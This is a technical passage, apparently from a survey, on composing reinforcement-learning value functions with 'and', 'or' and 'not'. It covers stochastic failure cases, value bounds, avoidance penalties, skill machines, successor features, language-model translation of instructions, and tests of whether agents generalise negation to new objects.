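For "g1 or g2", action 3 never fails. But the composition rule scores each action by its best single goal, which gives 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, so the agent picks action 1 or 2 and fails a fifth of the time. A penalty of −1 for ending at a wrong goal lowers action 3's score further, to 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, whether the agent is pursuing g1 or g2.

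The slices are correct here. With two possible rewards, pursuing g1 is the same problem in every task where g1 is a desired goal, whether or not the results of the agent's actions are certain, so the slice for g1 can still come from the universal task. The mistake is in the last step, where the agent chooses one goal and heads for it. In a deterministic world this loses nothing, because every plan that finishes ends at one known goal. When outcomes are random, a plan can be good because it might reach any of several acceptable goals, and no single slice includes all of those possibilities.

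Adding the values for g1 and g2 would give the right answer in this example, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, but it can fail with as few as two moves. If a door opens with probability 0.6 and leads to a fork where the agent can walk to either goal, each goal is worth 0.6 and the sum is 1.2. Another action that reaches g1 for certain and never g2 has a sum of only 1, so the agent would choose the door and succeed 60% of the time instead of always. The two values of 0.6 assume different choices at the fork, and the agent can make only one.

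Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof constructed an extreme case, a world with one starting state and one action for every set of goals. The action for a set of k goals takes the agent to one of them with equal probability and carries a penalty of 0.5/k². The following are some of the expected totals with three goals.

| Desired goals | Action for {g1} | Action for {g1, g2} | Action for {g1, g2, g3} |
|---|---|---|---|
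| g1 | **0.50** | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| g1 or g2 | 0.50 | **0.88** | 0.61 |
| g1, g2 or g3 | 0.50 | 0.88 | **0.94** |

In each row the best action is the one whose set exactly matches the desired goals. With a larger set, the agent might end at an unwanted goal. With a smaller one, it is still certain to reach a desired goal but gets a lower total reward. Each of the $2^{|\mathcal{G}|} - 1$ non-empty goal sets therefore has its own best action, where $|\mathcal{G}|$ is the number of goals. Three goals give seven best actions, and sixteen give 65,535.

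Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof conclude that no rule that takes a maximum or weighted average of a small number of policies' value functions can be optimal in every random world. In their example, however, the episode ends after one action, so an agent that stored each action's penalty and its chance of reaching each goal could add up the chances for the desired goals and get every case right. It would need an entry for each goal and action, not a separate solution for each goal set. This method fails when chance is combined with several moves, as at the fork behind the door. For random worlds in general, Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman's 2022 paper gives bounds on how far the composed behaviour falls short of the best possible, but doesn't guarantee that it is optimal.

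### Bounds without the special conditions

Adamczyk and colleagues asked what remains true if one gives up nearly all the conditions. Their tasks share the same states, actions and dynamics, but the dynamics can be random and the rewards can differ anywhere, including along the route. In this setting they bound the true value of a combined task by the ordinary value functions of its parts:

| Operator | Bound on the true value $Q$ of the combined task | Type of bound |
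|---|---|---|
| "Or" | $Q \geq \max\{Q_1, Q_2\}$ | Lower |
| "And" | $Q \leq \min\{Q_1, Q_2\}$ | Upper |
| "Not", as reversal | $Q \geq -Q_1$ | Lower |

The reward for "or" at each step is the larger of the two tasks' rewards. An agent that follows its plan for either task therefore collects at least as much as it would on that task alone, so the maximum of the stored values is a lower bound on what it can achieve. It may do better. If one task gives a reward of 1 for a red coin, the other gives 1 for a blue coin, and collecting a coin doesn't end the episode, the agent can pick up both coins and collect 2, while the maximum of the stored values is 1. The case with three uncertain actions also fits the bound, since the stored values give 0.8 and the best action yields 1.

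For "and", the reward at each step is the smaller of the two tasks' rewards, so the true value can't exceed the smaller of the two tasks' best values. It can, however, fall far below that bound. In the four rooms, the bound for "top and left" is 1.6 and the true value is 1.4. If a wall closed off the top-left room, the bound would stay at 1.6 while the true value would drop to −0.4. An agent that uses the bound as its estimate can therefore badly overestimate an "and" task. For "or", the stored values can be too low but never too high.

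The bound for "not" applies only to reversal, and Adamczyk and colleagues' list contains no bound for the complement. The direction of a bound depends on the function that combines the rewards. Convex functions give lower bounds and concave functions give upper bounds, provided they meet some further conditions. In a deterministic world, those conditions are enough without convexity or concavity. A weighted average gives an upper bound, which fits the overshoot that Haarnoja and colleagues found.

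All three bounds are one-sided. Adamczyk and colleagues also derived the missing sides, but each contains a correction that is itself the value function of a new task, so the agent has to learn it. A follow-up paper, *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds* (Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni, 2023), derives both sides from any estimate of the values by measuring how far the estimate is from satisfying the Bellman equation. This requires that the agent can observe the new task's rewards. The interval can be very wide. With a discount factor of 0.99, meaning that each reward counts for 1% less with every step of delay, a mismatch of up to 0.1 in either direction puts the true value within 9.9 of the one-step estimate. In the four rooms, where the largest reward is 2, such an interval would be useless. It narrows as training reduces the mismatch, so it is mainly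 useful for speeding up further learning.

Good performance on an "or" task doesn't show that an agent has learned correct values. Adamczyk and colleagues trained a network on a maze task that rewarded both the left side and the bottom, and in one condition they applied the lower bound only when the agent chose its actions. That agent scored very well, but the network's values kept violating the bound long after its performance had levelled off. This was possible because solving either original task was enough to solve the combined one.

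### Why "not" is more sensitive to errors

The exact rules assume exact value functions, but a trained network only estimates them. Suppose every learned value is wrong by at most ε. A maximum or a minimum returns one of its inputs, so its result is also wrong by at most ε. The rule for "not" adds two estimates and subtracts a third, so its error can reach 3ε. This happens when the universal and empty values are both too low by ε and the value of the negated task is too high by ε.

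In the four rooms, a step away from a goal is worth 0.2 less than a step towards it, because the agent has to walk back. If ε is 0.04, this difference can shift by at most 0.08 when the values come from a lookup, a maximum or a minimum, so the agent still goes the right way. After a "not", the difference can shift by 0.24, which is enough to send the agent the wrong way.

The worst-case error doesn't grow with the length of the formula. Applying the rule for "not" twice with the same stored functions gives back exactly the original estimate, and any "not" in front of a bracket can move inside it, so "not (top and left)" becomes "not top or not left". Every formula therefore reduces to maxima and minima over base tasks and negated base tasks, each with an error of at most 3ε. However, longer formulas do give the agent more chances to act on a bad estimate.

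Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof proposed this sensitivity to explain a difference between their lookup method and the original algebra in a random world. They used a grid of sixteen rooms, in which the agent's moves sometimes went in the wrong direction, and grouped the formulas by the share of base tasks that carried a "not". When moves went wrong half the time, the lookup method's advantage in total reward grew steadily with that share:

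| Share of base tasks with "not" | Observations | Advantage, no wrong moves | Advantage, half of moves wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 5 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 20–40% | 146 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| 40–60% | 1,497 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| 60–80% | 184 | 0.03 | 1.34 |
| 80–100% | 7 | 0.04 | 2.34 |

The top and bottom groups are tiny, but the three in the middle show the same trend. The world's randomness can't explain it alone, because with exact values both methods would still produce identical slices. The advantage must come from errors in learning, which are larger when the same action can have different results. The pattern was much less clear with four rooms, where each group contained between one and six tasks, and it disappeared in the six-object video game, where only one of the five test formulas contained a "not".

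Only the complement rule has this weakness. Reversal, −Q, uses one stored function, and its error is at most ε. The lookup method also avoids the problem because it applies "not" to a list of goals, which requires no estimation.

The same difference between the operators causes trouble when actions are continuous, such as a force and a direction. An agent can't compare infinitely many actions, so it relies on a stored policy that proposes one. Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, compare the values of the actions that two policies propose, then take the higher-valued action for "or" and the lower-valued one for "and". Negation combines three functions by subtraction, and the result has no policy attached to it, so they trained a separate policy for every negated task. Where the two-function lemma applies, this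 extra training may be unnecessary. The best route to a goal is then the same in every task, so the policy for reaching that goal in the universal task should also work after a negation.

### Keeping away from something

Even with perfect values, an agent told "not knife" may walk over the knife to reach the spoon, as on the map of six squares. Leahy and colleagues state that the original algebra "cannot handle problems of avoidance", and they changed the rewards so that it could.

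Their maps contain labelled regions, any of which can be a goal. The ideal path, which they call pure, enters no labelled region except the one where it ends. When no such path exists, they offer two ways to choose another. Under minimum violation, the agent enters as few other labelled regions as possible. Under prioritized safety, it avoids the regions that the instruction excludes, even if this means entering more of the others.

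Both work through penalties that grow by a fixed factor, $C_p$, which must be at least the length of the longest detour the agent might need. With a step reward of −0.1 and a factor of 10, a step inside an unwanted region earns −1, and a step inside a specifically excluded region earns −10. Stopping at an undesired goal also earns −10, and stopping anywhere other than the goal the agent is pursuing earns −100. With these ratios, any reasonable detour loses less reward than a single step through an unwanted region. On the six squares, walking over the knife now earns −1 − 0.1 + 1 = −0.1 instead of 0.8, so the agent takes the detour, which earns 0.6.

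Leahy and colleagues proved that, under minimum violation, composing tasks with "and", "or" and "not" still gives the same behaviour as training on the combined task. This works because the penalty for crossing a region doesn't depend on the task. An agent heading for the spoon gets the same penalty for crossing the knife whether the instruction was "spoon", "not knife" or "anything". The total penalty for a route is therefore still the same for all tasks, and it still cancels in the subtraction.

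But this means that the agent avoids the knife no more than it avoids a cup or a fork. If one route to the spoon crosses the knife, and the only other route crosses a cup and a fork, the agent goes against the wishes of someone who said "don't touch the knife" and crosses it, because that route has one violation instead of two.

Prioritized safety handles that case by putting the larger penalty on the knife alone. But the best route to the spoon now depends on the instruction, so the subtraction rule no longer works and the agent has to learn "not knife" as a separate task. This roughly doubles the number of base tasks. The agent can still accept the same formulas, since every "not" can move inward until it applies to a single base task.

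Combining two of these separately learned exclusions can still fail. Suppose three corridors lead from a junction to the spoon. One crosses the knife, one crosses the scissors, and the third crosses two harmless mats. An agent that has learned "not knife" plans to cross the scissors, because that counts as one minor violation and the mats count as two. For the same reason, an agent that has learned "not scissors" plans to cross the knife. The corridor with the mats is the right one for "not knife and not scissors", but neither value function contains a plan that uses it. Whichever corridor the combined agent enters, at least one of the functions gives a low value to continuing, and turning back has the highest minimum. The agent keeps returning to the junction and trying again, and it never reaches the spoon. Leahy and colleagues call such endless loops "chattering".

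They offer two remedies, both of which require the designer to know something in advance. One is to train the whole exclusion, "neither knife nor scissors", as a single task, and use only one learned exclusion at a time. The other is to store additional routes, with a lighter penalty for crossing certain regions, so that the agent can take the route over the mats when it needs to. Covering every possible set of regions would multiply the storage by $2^{|\mathcal{G}|}$, the same exponential growth that composition was supposed to prevent.

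In their own grid world, Leahy and colleagues combined learned exclusions without either remedy and found that this often worked. In the environments with trained networks, they demonstrated the method on selected trajectories with the best policies from four training runs, which shows that it can work but not how reliably. The penalties also made training harder. In the image-based game, the agent first had to learn to reach objects without penalties, and only then to avoid the others on the way. The peer-reviewed version, *Run-Time Task Composition with Safety Semantics* (2024), keeps both kinds of safety, and *Comp-LTL* (2024) uses safety-aware policies as building blocks for plans in linear temporal logic. Such plans depend on avoidance, because touching the wrong region on the way can count as completing a different step of the formula.

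## Experiments that compose learned value functions

The proofs do not show how well composition works with values that an agent has estimated. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman first tested this in 2020, in a grid world small enough to store the values in a table and in a video game where a neural network had to estimate them from the screen.

### Four rooms and six objects

The grid world was the building with four rooms. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained an agent on the base tasks "top" and "left", then composed its extended value functions to get values for the 16 tasks that two base tasks can express. The agent kept a list of the goals it had reached so far and updated its values for each of them after every step, so a single walk down a corridor improved its estimates for several rooms. An extended value function still took more steps to learn than an ordinary one, but only by a constant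 factor.

When the building met all the conditions of the proof, the composed policies were optimal over 100,000 episodes from random starting squares. A second version added goals along the walls, for a total of 40. With that many goals, the agent needs six base tasks by the paper's formula, or seven according to the caption of its graph.

In the six-object video game, the network took two images as input, the current screen and a picture of a goal, and estimated the value of each action for reaching that goal. It learned the base tasks "blue" and "square". In this first test, the objects stayed in place and only the agent's starting point changed.

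Nangue Tasse and colleagues then composed three tasks: "blue or square", "blue and square", and "blue or square, but not a blue square". Only the third task uses "not". They report that the agent acted optimally on all three without further learning. "Blue or square" is the weakest test, as "or" goals usually are.

In the appendix, they broke the conditions of the proof one at a time. They first added a bonus for being near a goal, so that rewards no longer differed only at the goals. In a task with one goal, the bonus was 0.1 at the goal and about 0.04 two squares away, so it could at most cancel the penalty for a step. They also let each task have its own end states, so that stopping at an unwanted goal no longer ended the episode. The composed policies were still optimal or very close to it on most of the 16 tasks. The same was true when the agent's moves sometimes went in the wrong direction.

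Nangue Tasse and colleagues also loosened the rules of the video game. The agent now collected an object by touching it, and the objects were placed at random in every episode. It learned "purple", "blue" and "square" as base tasks and again did well on three compositions. Touching a desired object ended the episode, so the agent could not go on to reach any other object, and the learned values dropped sharply around desired objects. The researchers expect that the network's estimation errors will generally harm performance far more than these violations of the theory's assumptions.

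### Two functions against a full set of base tasks

The 2020 experiments had no competing method that could handle all three operators. In 2026, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof introduced one, a lookup method that needs only the value functions of the universal and empty tasks, and tested it against the original algebra. They used buildings with 4, 8 and 16 goals, the six-object game, and two environments for tasks with several steps. These two were Office Gridworld, where an agent delivers coffee and mail without breaking decorations, and Safety Gym, where a simulated robot steers by choosing a direction and a force.

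| Environment | Functions learned with base tasks | Functions learned for the lookup | Result after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms, 4 / 8 / 16 goals | 4 / 5 / 6 | 2 | Identical returns |
| Six-object game | 4 | 2 | Similar returns |
| Office Gridworld | 13 | 2 | Nearly equal; both reach full success |
| Safety Gym | 6 | 2 | Similar returns and success rates |

The extra base tasks brought no benefit by the end of training. Earlier in training, the comparison depends on how training is counted, but in the rooms the lookup method was ahead even when each function received the same number of episodes. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof suggest that taking the maximum and minimum hurts performance while the values are still inaccurate. With exact values, reaching a room is always worth more when that room is a desired goal than when it isn't. Early in training, the estimates may reverse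 this order for some squares. A maximum then takes some values from one function and some from the other, and the result may not describe any sensible route. The lookup avoids this mixing because it always takes all the values for a goal from a single function.

In the game the order was reversed. With equal training for each function, the original method reached its final return sooner. But it had four functions to train, and when Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof counted the training for all four, the lookup method reached near-optimal returns first. The test was also easier for the original method because it had learned two of the five tasks, "blue" and "square", directly and only had to compose the other three.

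The lookup was also faster to compute, and the difference grew with the number of goals. This speed matters mainly when an agent receives many formulas, because it has to repeat the calculation for each one.

### When half the moves go wrong

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof tested uncertain moves by replacing the intended direction with another chosen at random in 0 to 50% of moves. They retrained every function at each noise level, and the action for stopping at a goal always worked. At low noise levels, both methods stayed near the best possible return, in line with the 2020 appendix. At higher levels, both fell short of it, the original method by more. The table gives the lookup method's average lead in total reward, computed from their results, which they list by share of negations.

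| Moves that go wrong | 4 goals | 8 goals | 16 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 30% | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 1.68 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

A lead of 1.68 equals about 17 steps at 0.1 per step. The lead is very small until about a fifth of the moves go wrong, and then it grows quickly.

In the six-object game, the two methods had nearly the same return at every level, and both stayed below the optimum. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof attribute the similar returns to the game's simple formulas, which have fewer operations for errors to pass through. Formula length can't be the whole explanation, because the lead was largest in the four-goal building, where the formulas are shortest (though that average covers only 14 tasks). The scarcity of "not", the operator most sensitive to errors, fits the results better.

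### Chaining composed skills into plans

A skill machine, from the paper *Skill Machines*, composes a new set of values for each stage of an instruction. This lets it handle order and avoidance, such as going to a button and then to a cylinder without entering a blue region.

A program first converts the instruction, written in linear temporal logic, into a small diagram of stages. The agent has to reach the button in the first stage and the cylinder in the second. Entering a blue region at either stage leads to a dead end. A planning algorithm then scores each transition in the diagram by whether it can still lead to success. At each stage, the system aims for the transition with the highest score and avoids those with a score of zero. For the first stage, this gives the formula "button and not blue". The system composes the learned values for that formula, and the agent follows them until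 it reaches the button, which starts the second stage.

To handle avoidance, Nangue Tasse and colleagues added a memory. If the agent starts outside the blue regions and later enters one, a marker switches on and stays on. Stopping at the button with the marker on is then a different end state from stopping there with the marker off. Avoidance becomes a complement, since "never enter blue" means "end with the marker off". The markers lengthen the list of end states, because every combination of conditions and markers can be one. Three kinds of place and one marker give up to 16 end states, and five object properties with a marker for each give up to 1,024.

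Nangue Tasse and colleagues proved that an agent following this procedure always completes the instruction if it can carry out every transition in the diagram from any position. A robot shut in by blue regions would not meet this condition. The route may also be longer than necessary, because the system optimises one stage at a time. For example, an agent told to get coffee and then go to the office walks to the nearest coffee machine, even if one slightly further away is next to the office.

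Experiments in Office Gridworld used 11 basic skills, trained once for 100,000 steps, to carry out four instructions. The longest instruction was to deliver mail until none remained, then deliver coffee while people were in the office, and finally patrol four rooms, without breaking a decoration. The competing methods learned the instructions directly, with 400,000 training steps in each experiment. Ordinary Q-learning, a standard method for learning action values, struggled to learn to deliver both coffee and mail and failed completely on the longest instruction. The composed skills performed close to the optimum from the start. Where they fell short, further training starting from them gave the best final results of any method.

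The same approach came very close to the optimum on average in the six-object game, where the agent had to repeat each task for up to 50 steps. It sometimes failed on two of the four instructions:

- Pick up blue objects or squares, but never blue squares.
- Pick up a blue object that is not a square, then a square that is not blue.

Both instructions contain exclusions, but so does a third that Nangue Tasse and colleagues did not single out. It specified a blue object, a purple object and then one that is neither, which in this game means a beige one. They attribute the failures to difficult constraints and to small errors in the learned skills that accumulate over a long task. The program that built the plan had processed "not" correctly, so the failures did not come from misreading the word.

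The original evidence for Safety Gym consists of example paths. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof later measured success over 500 episodes for each of six instructions, though with only two training runs. Performance improved with training, and skill machines that used the lookup did about as well as those that used the arithmetic operators.

### Giving the unwanted object a negative weight

An agent can also represent an exclusion as a price. It keeps a count of events such as picking up a spoon or a knife, and the person gives each event a weight, which may be negative. The agent stores a successor feature for each event, which is the number of times it expects the event to happen if it follows a given policy, with later events counting for less:

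$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{i} \phi_{t+i} \,\middle|\, s,a\right] \qquad Q^{\pi}_{w}(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a) \cdot w$$

Here φ lists the events at each step, γ is the discount factor, and w lists the weights. *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) describes the weights as preferences for events that may be desirable or undesirable. Once an agent has stored these expectations, it can immediately compute a policy's value under any weights. The weights can be any real numbers (*The Option Keyboard*, 2021), so negative weights need no special treatment.

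In generalised policy improvement, the agent evaluates every policy in its library under the new weights and takes the action with the highest value under any of those policies. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) explains that the method's guarantee is only relative to the policies in the library, so it means little if none of them suits the task.

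Suppose an agent has learned one policy for fetching spoons and another for fetching knives. A spoon lies two moves away, with a knife on the square in between, and a detour around the knife takes five moves. The agent picks up whatever it touches. A person gives spoons a weight of 1 and knives a weight of −0.5, and the discount factor is 0.9. The direct route is worth −0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4, and the detour is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so the agent should take the detour.

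The agent won't take the detour, because neither policy would complete it. After one step into the detour, the direct route to the spoon takes three moves and the rest of the detour takes four, so the spoon policy would turn around and pick up the knife. The agent values a first step into the detour at 0.32, less than the 0.4 for walking straight ahead. The knife policy gives a negative value for either step. So the agent walks over the knife, even though it has the correct weight and accurate predictions for both policies.

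Adding a policy trained to fetch spoons while avoiding knives solves the problem, because that policy would continue along the detour. The choice of policies for the library therefore matters, and it is the subject of both the 2021 paper on behaviour bases and the later *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025). A library of only object-seeking policies can still produce some avoidance, because the agent chooses again after every step, but in this example one step isn't enough to reveal the better route.

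A negative weight also differs from a complement. The complement "not knife" would send the agent to the spoon. If the only weight is −1 for knives, an agent that stands still gets 0, the highest possible total, so it has no reason to fetch anything. The person must also give positive weights to the objects worth fetching. Weights can't express "blue and square" if the only events are "picked up something blue" and "picked up a square". With a weight of 1 for each, a blue square gets 2, but a blue circle still gets 1, the same kind of partial credit that averaging gives.

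### Sentences that a language model turns into formulas

People usually give instructions in sentences, which must be translated into formulas before the agent can combine its value functions. In *Learning to Follow Language Instructions with Compositional Policies* (2021), Cohen, Nangue Tasse and colleagues used T5, a small language model, to translate instructions into expressions such as "pickup_red and pickup_ball". The agent already had value functions for three types of object and six colours. It learned 18 tasks one after another, each a colour combined with a type. After the first task, it needed 86% fewer training steps to learn another. When the language model started with random weights instead of weights pretrained on web text, the reduction was only 6%. Quick learning therefore depended on the language model's pretraining as well as on value functions that combine well.

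They also found that the large penalty for ending at the wrong goal could be reduced to −0.1, the same as the penalty for each step, with no discernible change in the success of the composed policies. However, all 18 tasks used only "and".

*Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2025) extended the system to all three operators. Its agent, CERLLA, handles 162 instructions in a grid world with 18 kinds of object, each defined by a colour and a type, such as a yellow box. Each kind has eight instructions, from "pick up a yellow box" to "pick up an object that is not yellow or not a box", which makes 144. The other 18 instructions name or exclude a single colour or type. Of the 162 instructions, 117 contain a "not".

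The learned values come from 19 million training steps without any language. The empty task used one million steps and the universal task used 18 million, one million for each kind of object. Cohen and colleagues then built the nine base functions by taking the values for each object from one of these two tasks, the same shortcut that Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof later analysed. Each base function succeeded 98% of the time.

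To learn the translation, the system gives the language model GPT-4 an instruction and up to ten earlier examples, and GPT-4 generates ten candidate formulas. The formulas refer to the base functions only as "Symbol_0" to "Symbol_8", so the names don't indicate which one means "red". A fixed program composes the values for each candidate and runs the resulting policy for 100 episodes. If at least 92% succeed, the system saves the instruction and formula as an example for later prompts.

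After 600,000 steps of this second phase, CERLLA succeeded in 92% of episodes, as often as an agent that received the correct formulas. A single network that learned to map images and sentences directly to action values reached about 80% after 21 million steps. This gap understates CERLLA's lead, because an agent can often succeed by chance. The list of instructions includes the exact opposite of every task, so on average half of the 18 kinds of object are acceptable. Each scene contains one acceptable object and four random ones. If the random ones are drawn evenly from all 18 kinds, an agent that ignores the instruction and picks up any object succeeds about 60% of the time. Chance success is higher for some instructions, such as "not yellow or not a box", for which 17 of the 18 kinds are acceptable.

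The 92% is not a zero-shot result, because the system could try out formulas on the same tasks. Cohen and colleagues tested generalisation separately by training on a random half of the instructions and testing on the other half. With GPT-4, the system succeeded about as often on new instructions as on the trained ones. The single network did much worse on the new ones, even after 21 million training steps. The new instructions combined familiar words in new ways, since a random half of the list almost certainly includes every colour and type, and many uses of "not".

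GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, did no better than the single network after two million steps in the experiment with all 162 instructions. Some of the formulas that passed its tests were oddly long. For "pick up a grey object or not a key", it saved a formula that amounts to "a ball of a certain other colour, or a grey object that is not a box, or anything that is not a key". The first part adds nothing, because the third already includes every ball, and the second adds only the grey key. The formula selects exactly the right objects, so no test of the agent's behaviour could distinguish it from the simple version.

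In CERLLA, the language model turns the word "not" into a symbol, and ordinary code turns the symbol into a calculation on the learned values. As in the other systems that compose extended values, the network that estimates those values never receives the "not". If such an agent correctly follows "yellow, but not a box", its values were accurate enough for the calculation, but this isn't evidence that the network has learned negation. The single network in the comparison had to learn from rewards alone how "not" changes an instruction, and it failed to apply this reliably to new combinations.

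## Training agents on "not" and testing them on new objects

Researchers test whether a network can learn "not" on its own by leaving some negated instructions out of its training. An agent might learn "find a book", "find a duck" and "find something that is not a book", and then have to follow "find something that is not a duck". It has practised "duck" and "not", but never together. The network has to learn what "not" does from rewards, because no outside program translates the word for it.

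Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, ran this test in a simulated 3D room. The agent has a first-person view and 26 actions for moving, looking around and handling objects. Each trial puts two different objects at random positions. For "find a box", the agent earns a reward if it comes within two metres of the box and keeps looking at it for five time steps. For the negated instruction, one of the two objects is again a box, but the agent has to find the other one.

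The agent practised the affirmative instruction with every object, but the negated one with only 6, 40 or 100 objects, depending on the experiment. The test used eight objects that the agent had never seen in a negated instruction, among them a teddy, a cushion and a rubber duck.

| Words negated in training | Accuracy on those words | Accuracy on the eight new words |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
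| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

With two objects in the room, guessing gives 0.5. The same kind of agent had far less trouble with verbs. After it had learned to lift every small object and to put 20 of them on a bed or a tray, it could put the others there with over 90% accuracy. Putting a new object on a bed takes dozens of well-chosen movements, while "not" only requires the agent to walk to the other object.

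### Why 0.40 reveals more than 0.50

An agent could score 0.50 by, for example, ignoring instructions, always walking to the nearer object, or choosing at random because the phrase is new. None of these gives 0.40, as long as each object in a pair is equally likely to be named. To score below half, an agent has to recognise the named object and go to it more often than chance.

So the word "duck" still affected where the agent went, and "not" failed to reverse the effect. The effect was modest, since an agent that guessed in four trials out of five and walked straight to the duck in the fifth would also score 0.40. Hill and colleagues give no spread across training runs for these figures, so the true rate could be somewhat closer to chance. Li and colleagues found a much stronger effect in pretrained robots, where one model trained only on affirmative instructions succeeded on about 1% of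 negated ones.

An agent could reach the published average of 0.78 by being right about 78% of the time on each new word, or by handling four or five of the eight words perfectly and guessing on the rest. In the second case, "not" would work for some objects and not at all for others, which is far from a reusable operator.

### "Not x" as a memorised list

Hill and colleagues suspect that the agent trained on only six words ("basketball", "book", "bottle", "candle", "comb" and "cuboid block") learned each negated phrase as a list of training objects. "Not book" would then mean "basketball, bottle, candle, comb or cuboid block". An agent with six such lists would make no mistakes in training, but it would have no list for "not duck".

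This account doesn't explain the 0.40 on its own. If "not duck" were just an unknown phrase, the agent should guess between a duck and a teddy. To score below chance, it must also fall back on the word it knows, "duck", which it has learned to approach. An easy test of the account would be to give the agent "not book", which it has practised, in a room with a book and a teddy. If the account is right, the agent should do badly even though the phrase is familiar, because the teddy isn't on the list. Hill and colleagues report no trials of this kind.

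It does help explain the effect of more words. Six negated words require six lists of five objects, or 30 entries, but 100 words require 9,900. At some point it becomes easier for a network to learn one rule, "go to the object that doesn't match the noun", than to store all the lists. Accuracy on the training words fell from 1.00 to 0.91 as the set grew, as one would expect if memorising became harder.

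The three training sets differ in more than size, however. The 40 words are mostly household items, tools and toys. Only about nine of them reappear in the 100-word set, which otherwise includes many furniture items and appliances. Some of the gain from 0.60 to 0.78 could therefore come from the kinds of objects rather than their number. Hill and colleagues say they have no explanation for why the agent generalises when it does.

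### Reliable and deceptive instructions

An accuracy score works well when an agent makes one choice between two objects. But many agents collect rewards on larger maps, where a high total can come from moving quickly as well as from following the instruction. León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2020) designed a control to separate these two causes in *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

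They wrote instructions in a small formal language. "Iron" means "get iron", "iron ~" means "get something different from iron", and "iron ∨ axe" means "get iron or an axe". This "not" is the complement reading, which they chose so that they could compare their results with those of Hill and colleagues. The "~" comes after the object for a practical reason. When it came first, the agents concentrated on the affirmative instructions and could get stuck there, perhaps because the first symbol alone was enough to tell the two kinds apart. Ordinary code split longer instructions into steps, so the network saw one short task at a time. (Other agents receive a whole temporal formula as input.)

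One environment was a grid modelled on the video game Minecraft. Each object was a random pattern of 9 by 9 grey values, and the instruction appeared as a row of pictures above the map. For "iron ~", the agent saw a picture of the iron it had to leave alone, so it didn't need to learn any names. The training set had 6 or 20 objects. With 6, there were only 42 instructions: 6 affirmative, 6 negated and 30 with "or". The test objects were patterns the agent had never seen.

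Each control map has two objects, one that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives a penalty of 1. A reliable instruction directs the agent to the rewarded object, and a deceptive one directs it to the penalised object. If the axe is rewarded and the iron penalised, the reliable negated instruction is "iron ~" and the deceptive one is "axe ~". Instructions were always reliable in training, so agents had no incentive to ignore them.

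| What the agent does with the instruction | Under "iron ~" (reliable) | Under "axe ~" (deceptive) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows it | Gets the axe, rewarded | Gets the iron, penalised |
| Ignores all of it | Same result on average | Same result on average |
| Overlooks only the "~" | Gets the iron, penalised | Gets the axe, rewarded |

So a good agent should do well with reliable instructions and badly with deceptive ones. León and colleagues required the score with reliable instructions to be about twice the score with deceptive ones before they counted the result as evidence of generalisation.

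They compared four networks, which differed in the convolutional layers that process the image. Such a layer slides a small window across the image in fixed steps. In the first network, the layers were aligned, meaning that the window and the steps fit the squares of the grid and the output has one cell for each square. The ResNet, a standard design that Hill and colleagues also used, fits the grid only partly. The Atari network, another standard design, doesn't fit it at all. The fourth network had aligned layers that kept their random starting weights.

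The table gives results for new objects in the Minecraft-like grid, where a random walker scores 1. The last two columns give scores for negated instructions on the control maps, with reliable instructions first.

| Network | Ordinary maps, 6 training objects | "Not", 6 training objects | "Not", 20 training objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 2.87 | 3.82 / 3.81 | 3.94 / 3.97 |
| ResNet | 2.72 | 3.52 / 3.49 | 3.09 / 1.26 |
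| Aligned | 1.80 | 2.20 / 0.44 | 4.40 / 0.14 |
| Aligned, random weights | 2.58 | 2.23 / 1.04 | 2.25 / 0.94 |

After training on six objects, the ResNet earned 3.52 when the instruction was right and 3.49 when it was wrong, so it ignored the instruction. The aligned network earned 2.20 when the instruction was right and 0.44 when it was wrong. The second score was worse than a random walker's, which could happen only if the network was following the instruction towards the penalised object.

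The ranking was the opposite on the ordinary maps, where the aligned network came last and the two networks that ignored instructions came first. Speed is probably the reason, since each step subtracts 0.1 points. Finding an object 20 steps sooner therefore saves 2 points, as much as the difference between the right object and the wrong one. Negated instructions add to the problem because nearly every object on a crowded map is "something different from iron", so an agent that runs to the nearest object will usually be right.

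The same pattern appeared when León and colleagues gave their agents longer instructions, such as to get something other than grass, then get grass, and then use the workbench or the toolshed. With 20 training objects, the Atari network took fewer steps per instruction than the aligned network (21 against 33) but earned less reward (2.99 against 7.45).

The failures with six objects are little evidence about "not" in particular, because the agents also failed on affirmative instructions. On those, the ResNet scored 3.72 and 3.42 and the Atari network 3.89 and 3.92, so neither had learned to use a picture of a new object at all. The ResNet trained on 20 objects is more informative, because it followed both kinds of instruction.

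A second environment, MiniGrid, is closer to the experiment in the 3D room. Instructions arrive as text, and objects are combinations of colours and shapes. The agent practises affirmative instructions with all the objects, but "not" and "or" only with the training objects. With six objects, the agent using the ResNet again ignored negated instructions, scoring 3.02 and 2.97. With 20, it scored 5.05 and 0.20. No network achieved a clearer result on "not", even though the ResNet's layers don't fit the squares of MiniGrid at all.

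### Agents that learn half of an "or"

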